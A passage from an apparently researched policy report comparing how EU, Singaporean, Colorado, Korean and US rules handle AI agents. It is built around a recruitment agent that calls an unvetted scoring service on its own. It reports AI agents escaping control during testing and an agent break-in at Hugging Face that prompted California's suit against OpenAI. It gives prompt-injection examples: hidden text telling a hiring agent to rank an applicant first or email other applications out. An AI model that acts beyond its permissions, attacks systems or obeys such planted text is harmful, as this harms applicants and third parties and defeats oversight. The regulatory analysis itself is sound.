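Whether the exemption for testing before release applies may therefore depend on which models were involved. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, says that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. The exemption wouldn't cover Sol if it was already on sale in the EU. But Euronews describes the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market, and the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available there.

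Benifei thinks the AI Office has sufficient legal powers and mainly lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Benifei says the office can obtain access, run evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market", but that phrase does not settle the disputed case.

Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher who calls the Act product legislation, is more cautious. Gori sees no clear consensus on models still in testing and says that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". That seems the fairest description of the current law.

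Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is more concerned with whether the powers would achieve anything. Pandit considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but a company can respond that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit would rather check whether signatories keep their promises under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Regulators could also specify which safeguards they may demand, possibly including a block on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

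This last idea suits agents well because it restricts what the agent can reach, which is what matters in an escape, and it would still work after the company replaced the model.

### Who supervises an agent

The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, but only some of the agents built on them. Under the original Act, it had powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal made that authority exclusive and extended it to AI in very large online platforms, as Christoph describes. In its August account of enforcement, the Commission describes the same division and lists very large search engines alongside the platforms.

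The table applies it to four versions of the recruitment agent.

| Who makes or uses the agent | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor builds it on another company's model | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| The model company sells it | AI Office | AI Office |
| A very large online platform has it built in | AI Office | AI Office |
| An EU institution uses it to hire staff | AI Office | European Data Protection Supervisor |

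The arrangement clearly helps when one company makes everything, because a single regulator can examine the model and the agent together. In the vendor's case, a national inspector who suspects the model caused a bad shortlist has to work with the AI Office to find out, and the AI Office has no direct authority over the tool directory. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of authority and may delay intervention.

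Which authority supervises an agent can also depend on an engineering decision. If the vendor replaces the purchased model with one it has made itself, supervision moves from a national authority to the European Commission, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. It is harder to tell who supervises an agent that plans with its maker's model and gives some tasks to sub-agents running on another company's model. The Commission's short description of how supervision is divided assumes one underlying model.

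The split determines where a rejected applicant can complain. Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool, but only to report providers of systems that the office supervises. Applicant 117 would have to go to the national authority, and by the summer of 2026 only a handful of countries had told the Commission whom to contact. The Commission says that effective enforcement depends on member states giving those authorities adequate resources.

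### Staff and expertise

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, Stan put the number of staff in the unit that evaluates models at 36. That is little more than one person for each of the more than 30 companies it has to question, though only some of those companies make models with systemic risk.

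The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser. It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including bids for a contract to evaluate agents. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office.

Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. It also helped write an open letter urging EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter notes that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

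Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its call for more staff is unsurprising. But the point about self-declaration is right and applies particularly to agents. An inspector can read a company's safety documents in a few days, but checking whether an agent stays within its permissions over thousands of long runs requires access, computing power and people who know how to build such tests.

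### Draft rules for proceedings

The Commission has drafted procedural rules for cases that the AI Office brings over AI systems. The draft rules would cover an agent that a model company sells. Separate rules cover cases about the model itself, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic may face.

Under the draft, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, broadly supports the rules on time limits and access but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

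Long time limits make sense for agents, whose failures may go unnoticed for years. Suppose the model company had sold the recruitment agent itself, and its breach ended on 14 February 2028. The AI Office could normally impose a fine until February 2033, or until February 2038 if it kept taking investigative steps. But the logs might be gone by August 2028 unless the office had already ordered the company to keep them.

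## Which gaps do other EU laws fill?

The AI Act leaves some harms largely uncovered. Most agents aren't high-risk, so few duties apply to them beyond the bans and the transparency rules. A third party whose tool an agent finds on its own may have no duties under the Act. The Act also provides for fines but not compensation, so even a clear breach wouldn't by itself get applicant 117 any money.

Nannini and colleagues count at least ten other EU laws that may apply to an agent, depending on what it does. For example, the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of messages, applies to an agent that reads an inbox to draft replies. Data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive are the most relevant to the harms above.

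### Responsibility for personal data

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation uses an agent to handle personal data, whatever the agent's risk class. The controller, which decides why and how to process the data, has the main responsibility. In the recruitment example, the controller is the employer. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, it is a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

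*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies these roles to agents. It treats an agent as a means of processing that the controller has chosen. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an organisation remains legally responsible for an agent it deploys, even when the agent acts autonomously, and note that the Dutch authority issued a similar warning in the same month. The AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the employee who was supposed to supervise the agent. The employer therefore couldn't blame HR-27, who approved the emails.

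This avoids a problem that the AI Act leaves open, which is who is responsible when nobody decided to add the new tool. The employer chose to select staff with this agent, even if it never chose to score anyone's personality. The GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that it complies, so not knowing about the tool call would count against the employer.

The role of the company behind a tool depends on what the agent exchanges with it. The AEPD goes through several cases:

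- If the agent looks up something impersonal, such as opening hours, and the service can't link the request to anyone, the service has no role under data protection law.
- If the agent sends personal data so that the service can process it for the controller, the service is a processor.
- If the agent fetches personal data from another organisation's records, that organisation is a controller too.
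- If the agent sends personal data to an organisation that has its own reasons for using it, such as an insurer settling a clinic's bill, there are again two controllers.

The scoring service most resembles a processor, since it scored the letters for the employer. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with every processor and allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, but the employer had checked nothing. If the scoring company also kept the letters to train its own models, it became a controller for that use, and the employer would need a legal basis for handing them over.

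The GDPR clearly required someone to have an agreement in place before the agent's first call, while it was arguable whether Article 25(4) of the AI Act did. Standard terms can be enough if they contain the right clauses, but the AEPD doesn't want agents to accept contracts or give consent without some control. It suggests a catalogue of approved services that also works as a whitelist, with stricter limits for particular tasks. That would have stopped the call, but the toolset would no longer have been open-ended.

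The guide also recommends more detailed records than Article 12 of the AI Act clearly requires. It advises logging the sources an agent consults, the services it uses, and its inputs and outputs, within the privacy limits on logs. But the guide comes from one national authority, and courts don't have to follow it.

### What the agent remembers

An agent's memory poses a separate data protection problem, because data stored for one task can resurface in another. The AEPD suggests dividing memory by activity, case and user, setting expiry dates, and making the contents searchable so that somebody can correct or delete them.

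If the recruitment agent had saved the 40 scores and reused them for a vacancy in May, anyone who reapplied would have started with an old score they had never seen. If applicant 117 asked for erasure, the employer would have to find the score in the agent's memory and get the scoring company to delete its copy.

That may still not be enough, because an agent can also store rules it has worked out from past cases. If it had concluded from the scores that formal letters come from reliable people, deleting every score would leave that rule in place, and it isn't obvious that the rule counts as anybody's personal data. Nannini and colleagues point out that a vendor also needs limited, auditable and erasable memory to comply with the AI Act, because accumulated memories are one cause of drift.

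### The rule of 2

The AEPD adopts a rule of thumb from computer security called the "rule of 2". Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

1. It processes input that nobody has checked.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It takes actions automatically.

The rule is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. An applicant could use white text on a white page to tell the agent to rank them first, or to email the other applications to an outside address. Nannini and colleagues trace the rule to the programmer Simon Willison, who called the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta", and to a version for agents that Meta published in October 2025.

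At 09:02:51 the recruitment agent had all three properties: strangers had written the cover letters, the letters were full of personal details, and the agent sent them out without asking. HR-27 approved the emails later, but the AEPD regards a call to an internet service as an output in its own right. An employer that followed the rule would have made the agent ask for approval before the call, even though no attacker was involved.

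The rule wouldn't make the scores fairer, and an employee could formally satisfy it by clicking "approve" without reading. The AEPD presents it as a minimum. Controllers must still check that the data are accurate and send only what is necessary.

### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job interview very probably qualifies, because the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, counts decisions that exclude people among those with such effects. The employer's best defence is that HR-27 made the decision.

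To decide whether human involvement counts, the AEPD looks at whether the person had the authority to change the outcome, the training to judge it, the relevant information, and enough time for each decision. HR-27 presumably had the authority, but didn't know that a personality score existed. The agent finished its ranking at 09:03:21 and HR-27 approved all 200 emails at 09:41:10, which leaves at most 11 seconds per applicant, even if HR-27 did nothing else in between. The software seems to have made the decisions, and HR-27 only approved them.

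The rules on automated decisions may also apply to the scoring company. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer with 50,000 applications might argue necessity, but this one had only 40 letters to read. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The employer must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved, but nobody there knows how the service calculates conscientiousness.

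Unlike the AI Act's high-risk class, Article 22 doesn't depend on the provider's stated purpose. It therefore also covers the office assistant that ended up being used for recruitment, even if its terms of use exclude hiring.

### Tools in other countries

The directory's short description may have omitted the country where the scoring company processes its data. The employer needs to know this because Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. The employer may send the data if the Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses are in place. Otherwise it must rely on narrow exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

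If an agent causes extra transfers, the AEPD expects the controller to secure these guarantees, inform the people concerned and name the country in its records. A controller that can't do this should redesign the agent or choose another. A transfer to the United States is simplest if the recipient has joined the EU-US data framework, but *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), from the European think tank CFG, warns that these transfers depend on a weakening assumption about the rule of law there.

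Some commentators see a deeper problem, "agentic tool sovereignty", in which runtime tool calls escape the control of any one jurisdiction because neither the companies nor the authorities know beforehand which country's law will matter. They argue that legal control over cross-border services depends on somebody choosing a supplier, finding out where it operates and signing a contract. An agent instead picks a tool in seconds, from a server that may be anywhere, and may use a different one on the next run.

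The transfer rules show that this claim is overstated for personal data. The employer is established in the EU, so the GDPR binds it wherever the tool is. If the employer had no valid basis for sending the letters abroad, the transfer was illegal, and its national data protection authority can fine it and order it to stop.

The argument is much stronger as a point about enforcement. Once the letters have reached a company with no presence in the EU, a European authority has little practical power to get them back. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, but it is debatable whether scoring a letter for an employer counts as either. The service could also pass the text to another tool in a third country. The transfer rules in Chapter V also protect only personal data, so they wouldn't apply if an agent sent a company's unpublished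 source code to a foreign debugging service.

A vendor could have its software block any tool whose operator hasn't declared an approved location. That restores the advance check if the declaration is true.

### Cybersecurity duties

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include stand-alone software. According to Nannini and colleagues, the company must place the product on the market, and the product's intended or foreseeable use must include a connection to a device or network. A coding agent that customers install as an editor extension clearly qualifies, even though it isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

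An agent that customers use only through a website may not qualify, because its maker supplies a service rather than a software product. The law does cover "remote data processing" that a product needs to work. If the recruitment vendor sold a desktop program that processed data on the vendor's servers, the law would probably cover those servers as part of the product, but the vendor might have no duties under this law if it offered the same agent in a browser. The European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 addresses remote data processing and includes 67 practical examples.

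Makers of covered products have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The main duties, such as secure design, take effect on 11 December 2027.

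Standards will give agent makers limited help. Nannini and colleagues report that European bodies are preparing 41 standards for this law, including separate ones for products such as browsers and password managers but none for AI agents. One working group agreed to leave browsers with agent functions out of the browser standard because the technology was too new to standardise. Thirteen of the general technical standards are due only six weeks before the main duties begin. The general standards also don't cover prompt injection or agents that gain extra permissions by chaining tools.

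None of this would have changed the recruitment run. Nobody exploited a vulnerability, so there was nothing to report. A list of the agent's software components wouldn't have included a service the agent found later.

### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), so it covers an agent first sold in January 2028.

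A directive takes effect through national laws, and not all of these are ready. In Germany, the new rules apply to apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). In Austria, the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until parliament passes one, an injured Austrian generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

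ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the rules to agents. A company that develops an agent, or sells it under its own brand, is a manufacturer and can't use a contract clause to escape liability to the victim.

The Product Liability Directive's rules on defects suit agents better than anything in the AI Act. Under Article 7, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. A recital adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Nobody has to work out who "made" a change. Under Article 11, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control.

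Victims also get help with evidence. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and by then the company may no longer have the logs.

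The Directive's main limit is that it covers only certain kinds of damage: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so Nannini and colleagues seem to be wrong that strict liability applies when a financial agent recommends selling based on outdated data and its client loses money. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details must bear any losses. The Directive wouldn't help those customers recover purely financial losses.

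### What applicant 117 can claim

A recital to the Directive also says that discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves trigger liability. Applicant 117 lost an interview, so product liability would help only if the rejection caused a medically recognised illness. The Cyber Resilience Act would matter only if a security flaw in the agent had exposed the letter.

The GDPR is much more useful. Applicant 117 can ask the employer for a copy of their data, including the score and the names of the companies that received the letter. The employer normally has one month to answer. The applicant could first learn of the score this way, if they ask before the logs are gone. They can then complain to the data protection authority or sue the employer under Article 82, which covers financial loss and harm such as distress.

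The missing contract and the automated decision are both promising grounds for a claim, but applicant 117 must still prove damage and show that the breach caused it. The log, if it still exists, would help to show that the score decided the outcome. Compensation may be small, because the applicant lost only a chance at the job. If the service marked people down for a disability or ethnic origin, EU discrimination law would offer a separate claim.

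A planned AI Liability Directive would have made such cases easier by giving claimants access to evidence and relaxing the proof of causation. The Commission proposed it in 2022, citing discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as one example, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament split over reviving it in October. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That isn't a good answer for applicant 117, because the AI Act contains no right to compensation.

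### No general safety check before sale

Suppose a company sells consumers a personal agent that isn't high-risk. A family asks it to plan a mountain walk. The agent uses a directory to find a trail service that is no longer maintained, and sends the family along a path that collapsed two years ago. Did any law require the company to check, before selling the agent, that its ordinary use wouldn't injure people?

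Nannini and colleagues conclude that no other EU law filled the gap. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but they think it probably excludes stand-alone software, because lawmakers left software out of its definition of a product but expressly included it in the Product Liability Directive at about the same time. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover the family's case because it concerns attacks and unauthorised access, and nobody attacked their agent.

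The table shows the position for three versions of that agent.

| How the family gets the agent | General safety duty before sale | Cybersecurity duties | Liability for injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a website | Probably none | Probably none | Yes |
| As a program they install | Probably none | Yes | Yes |
| Built into a walking watch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conclusion is convincing but slightly too broad. The GDPR requires organisations to build in data protection before they start processing, and the AI Act's bans apply to every agent. But neither would have made the company test how its agent chooses trail services. A court could also reject the interpretation that the General Product Safety Regulation excludes software. Even then, the regulation would cover only consumer products, not an agent sold solely to businesses.

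Liability gives companies a reason to test their agents anyway, since the family could sue. That reason is weaker if the vendor is small and has no insurance. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis finding that traditional insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies, while specialist insurers cover only narrow ones.

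## How do laws and frameworks outside the EU treat agents?

Singapore addressed agents directly in voluntary guidance written after the EU's AI Act, and the US standards agency NIST has started work on standards for them. The binding laws in Colorado and South Korea also came after the Act but are closer to it. They regulate AI according to the decisions it affects, and neither was written with agents in mind. The recruitment agent's call to the scoring service would therefore have different consequences in each place.

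### New tools under guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The digital ministry, MDDI, presented the January version as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A revised version followed in May, with changes based on comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

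The framework separates an agent's autonomy, how far it decides its own steps, from its "action-space", what its tools and permissions allow it to do. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions autonomy but has no counterpart to action-space. When the recruitment agent found the scoring service, its action-space grew while its autonomy stayed the same.

IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools it needs, and to enforce that limit outside the model. Agents should connect only to servers on an approved list and run code in an isolated environment. The software should also refuse by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. An employer that followed this last recommendation would have stopped the call at 09:02:51, before the 40 letters were sent. Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law has an equivalent rule.

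Approved lists are hard to keep up to date. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol alone. To deal with this, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave its own staff coding agents that couldn't connect to any outside tool servers. In the next phase, it is adding approved servers a few at a time, starting with the design program Figma. Tencent's coding agent is less restrictive and runs a trust check the first time somebody connects a new server. Either method would let a toolset grow, but much more slowly than an agent could expand it alone.

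An agent can send an approved tool more personal data than the task requires. In a test that Google ran with the Singapore government, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. The recruitment agent could likewise send unnecessary details to a scoring service that the employer had properly vetted.

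### Identity and delegation

The recruitment agent called the scoring service through the employer's general account, so the call didn't identify the agent or whom it was acting for. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should list these identities and their permissions. An agent's authority should normally expire with the task or session, and it shouldn't exceed that of the person who delegated it. The organisation should record each delegation, and whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

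With these measures, the log would have linked the call to one agent working for HR-27 on job 311, which is more than the AI Act's logging rules clearly require. The log still wouldn't settle what HR-27's request covered.

IMDA admits that current identity systems mostly assume fixed permissions and a single user, and have trouble with an agent that serves several people or starts sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues connect this difficulty to an old security problem, the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something that the person asking had no right to do. Agents bring the problem back because the person who sets the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request can all be separate.

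NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent identity. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. The initiative is meant to produce voluntary guidelines and doesn't make vendors or employers responsible for anything. One of its stated aims is to cement American dominance in the technology. A good identity standard could still help European vendors, because the AI Act requires traceability but doesn't specify how to identify an agent.

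### Who would answer for the scoring call

Colorado's lawmakers had been trying to revise the state's AI law ever since it passed in 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), published in May by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

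Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "is used to materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing and loans. Coverage depends on how the technology is actually used, whereas the AI Act relies on the purpose a provider states. The Colorado law excludes conversational tools if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. But the exclusion is for tools that give information or generate content, so an office assistant that ranks applicants and books interviews would probably not qualify.

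The vendor would be a "developer" and the employer a "deployer", much as in the EU. The scoring company would probably be neither. The law exempts the maker of a component that somebody builds into a decision system without the maker's "actual knowledge". This spares ordinary online services from duties they couldn't foresee, but it also rewards a scoring company for not asking what its scores are for. (If a court treated the service as a complete decision tool instead of a component, this exemption wouldn't apply.)

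If the personality scoring had marked down disabled applicants, applicant 117 could sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The court would divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. The vendor would be liable only if the employer used the agent in a way that the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. The vendor would argue that it had done none of these for personality scoring, and the employer would reply that the vendor had configured the agent with the tool directory switched on. The employer's argument seems better, but the statute doesn't address tools that an agent finds by itself.

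Colorado also generally voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's part in discrimination. That would limit a vendor's ability to shift the risk of new tools onto its customers.

The main duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring. They fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. The vendor of an agent used in hiring would therefore be responsible for it, but an employer that only uses it internally probably wouldn't be. Operators of high-impact AI must plan for risks, provide for human supervision, and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe. Those documents wouldn't necessarily mention that the agent called a scoring service.

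### What applicant 117 would learn

Colorado's law is strongest on disclosure. Before deciding, the employer must give notice that it uses such technology. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. For rejections on 14 February 2028, the deadline would be 15 March. Applicant 117 wouldn't have to suspect anything to receive this description, whereas someone has to think of making a request for personal data under the GDPR.

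The notice might not mention the scoring service, though. Applicants can request the system's name, version and developer, and the sources of the personal data it used, but the employer must provide these details only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. Here the vendor doesn't know about the service, so the employer might explain only that its software ranked the applicants. Colorado's attorney general must issue rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require employers to name outside services.

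Applicant 117 could correct wrong facts but not the score itself, because the right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the agent had misread six years of experience as four, the correction would raise the total from 75 points to 77, enough for the top five. If the personality score of 71 had no basis, the only remedy under this law would be a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the software, so HR-27's batch approval wouldn't have qualified.

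Colorado requires the employer to keep its records for three years after the decision, until February 2031, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. But Colorado requires only the records reasonably necessary to show compliance, such as version numbers and lists of changes, and not an automatic log. An employer could keep every required record and still have no trace of the 40 letters, although it would then struggle to describe the software's role honestly.

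Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, criticises the law for not letting individuals sue. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company generally gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement begins. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems very little for a law covering hiring, lending, housing and insurance across the state.

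### Tool changes that nobody decided on

Under the AI Act, it is unclear whether an agent that finds a new tool has undergone a substantial modification. Colorado largely avoids the problem by defining an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's use. The recruiting agent's discovery of the scoring service doesn't meet this definition, because nobody chose it and the agent was still used for recruiting. Developers must also tell deployers about "material updates", such as patches and new versions. The vendor would therefore have to notify its customers if it later added the scoring service to the agent's standard tools, but not if each copy of the agent found the service on its own.

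This is clearer than the European rule and much cheaper for vendors, but drift almost never triggers a duty. A partial exception is that a developer must report changes in a system's limitations or in how it reduces risks, so a vendor that learned about the scoring and restricted the agent would have to tell employers. But Colorado doesn't require the vendor to monitor its agents after the sale, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, so the vendor may never learn about the scoring.

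Singapore's framework treats model updates, changed tools, unusual behaviour, and changes in the business or the law as reasons for a review. Small changes get a light review, while a change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. Unusual behaviour is enough to justify a review, so nobody has to establish who made the change. IMDA also recommends testing before deployment, including whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions. The organisation carries out these reviews and tests itself, and no authority checks the results.

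### California's suit against OpenAI

California has tried to use laws that don't mention AI to regulate agents. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

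In its complaint, California rejects the "rogue" AI explanation and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges deception, claiming that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responds that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

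California is seeking a court order to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation per defendant, the penalties would be at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled user as a violation. The court order would probably matter more than the penalties, since it could specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents.

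The allegations remain unproven. The filing was still the latest step in the case on 23 November, when The News International covered it in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The suit has a big advantage over the AI Act as a way to regulate agents because it doesn't depend on whether a model was on the market or still in testing, which is the main legal doubt about the EU's powers over the same incident. The company could also be liable even though no employee told the agents to attack, if it could have foreseen that they would. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that left a tool directory switched on.

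But lawsuits come after the harm, and these legal grounds fit some harms much better than others. One unfair shortlist is unlikely to count as a public nuisance. A California prosecutor could more plausibly pursue the recruitment vendor for deception, for example if it had advertised an agent as fully tested when the agent's directory was untested. These general laws don't require logs, so the prosecutor would have to rely on whatever records the vendor happened to keep.

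### What the voluntary frameworks lose

Singapore's guidance is more specific than any of the binding laws on tools, identity and delegation. It names tool providers as part of the supply chain, while the AI Act mentions them mainly as third parties who need an agreement. EU technical standards may not close the gap. The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the standards in preparation will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Guidance is also easier to revise because it doesn't require passing a law, and Singapore published a new version after four months.

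An employer can ignore the framework entirely. Most of its recommendations are phrased as things organisations "should consider" or "could" do. The framework gives Applicant 117 no right to be notified or to complain, and it sets no minimum period for keeping logs. An employer that let its agent use any tool would not have breached the framework, though it might have broken other laws.

It is also hard to tell whether the advice works. The framework's case studies come largely from the companies they describe. One covers X0PA, which sells recruitment agents and keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. IMDA recommends measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since a low rate or very fast answers may mean they are just clicking "approve". The X0PA case study gives neither figure, though a regulator could demand both.

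Voluntary guidance can still gain some legal force indirectly. A customer can write it into a contract. In a case like California's, a company that ignored published advice about untested tools would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

The table compares the regimes. The South Korean entries describe the Act itself, as passed in December 2024.

| Regime | Are agents named? | Who is responsible? | What must be recorded? | Is anything assessed before release? | What happens when tools change? |
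|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only in a list of codes for assessment bodies | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept at least six months | Yes, if high-risk, usually by the provider itself | New assessment after a substantial modification, but unclear for tools the agent finds |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Yes | The deploying organisation, with roles for others including tool providers | Nothing is compulsory, but it recommends logging actions and delegations | It recommends testing by the organisation | It recommends a review, and refusal of new actions that no policy covers |
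| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | Developer and deployer | Records that show compliance, kept three years | No | Notice of deliberate changes and material updates |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Documents on safety measures for high-impact AI | The company checks whether its AI is high-impact and should try to assess its effect on people's rights | No specific rule |
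| NIST's initiative (voluntary) | Yes | It assigns no responsibility | Nothing | Nothing | No rule |

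## What do legal scholars propose?

Singapore responded to agents' new tools with voluntary guidance, and Colorado based companies' duties on how they actually use their software. Most of the scholars below start from the EU's AI Act and disagree about how much of it must change. Their proposals concern four weaknesses in the Act: its reliance on the provider's stated purpose, unclear roles when nobody decided on a change, gaps in the records of tool calls, and uncertainty about whether a newly found tool requires reassessment.

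### Guidance and standards

The mildest proposals would not change the Act's text. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, want the committee that drafts the European standards to explain how a provider can meet the human oversight duties when an agent works autonomously. They also want it to define good data management for an agent that keeps collecting personal data in changing contexts, and to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks.

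They also want the AI Office to issue guidance for companies whose models carry systemic risk. It would explain to what extent these companies must foresee that others will build agents on their models, and what counts as adequate protection against loss of control. It would also settle who, if anyone, deals with harm that arises only when several agents interact.

The question about data is a good one because the Act's data rules are written for a finite dataset that the provider can check before the sale, but the recruitment agent created new personal data, the 40 scores, while it worked. None of the six questions covers who is responsible for a tool that an agent finds, or whether using it is a substantial modification. Both issues belong in the Commission's missing guidelines, for which Schnurr has suggested criteria.

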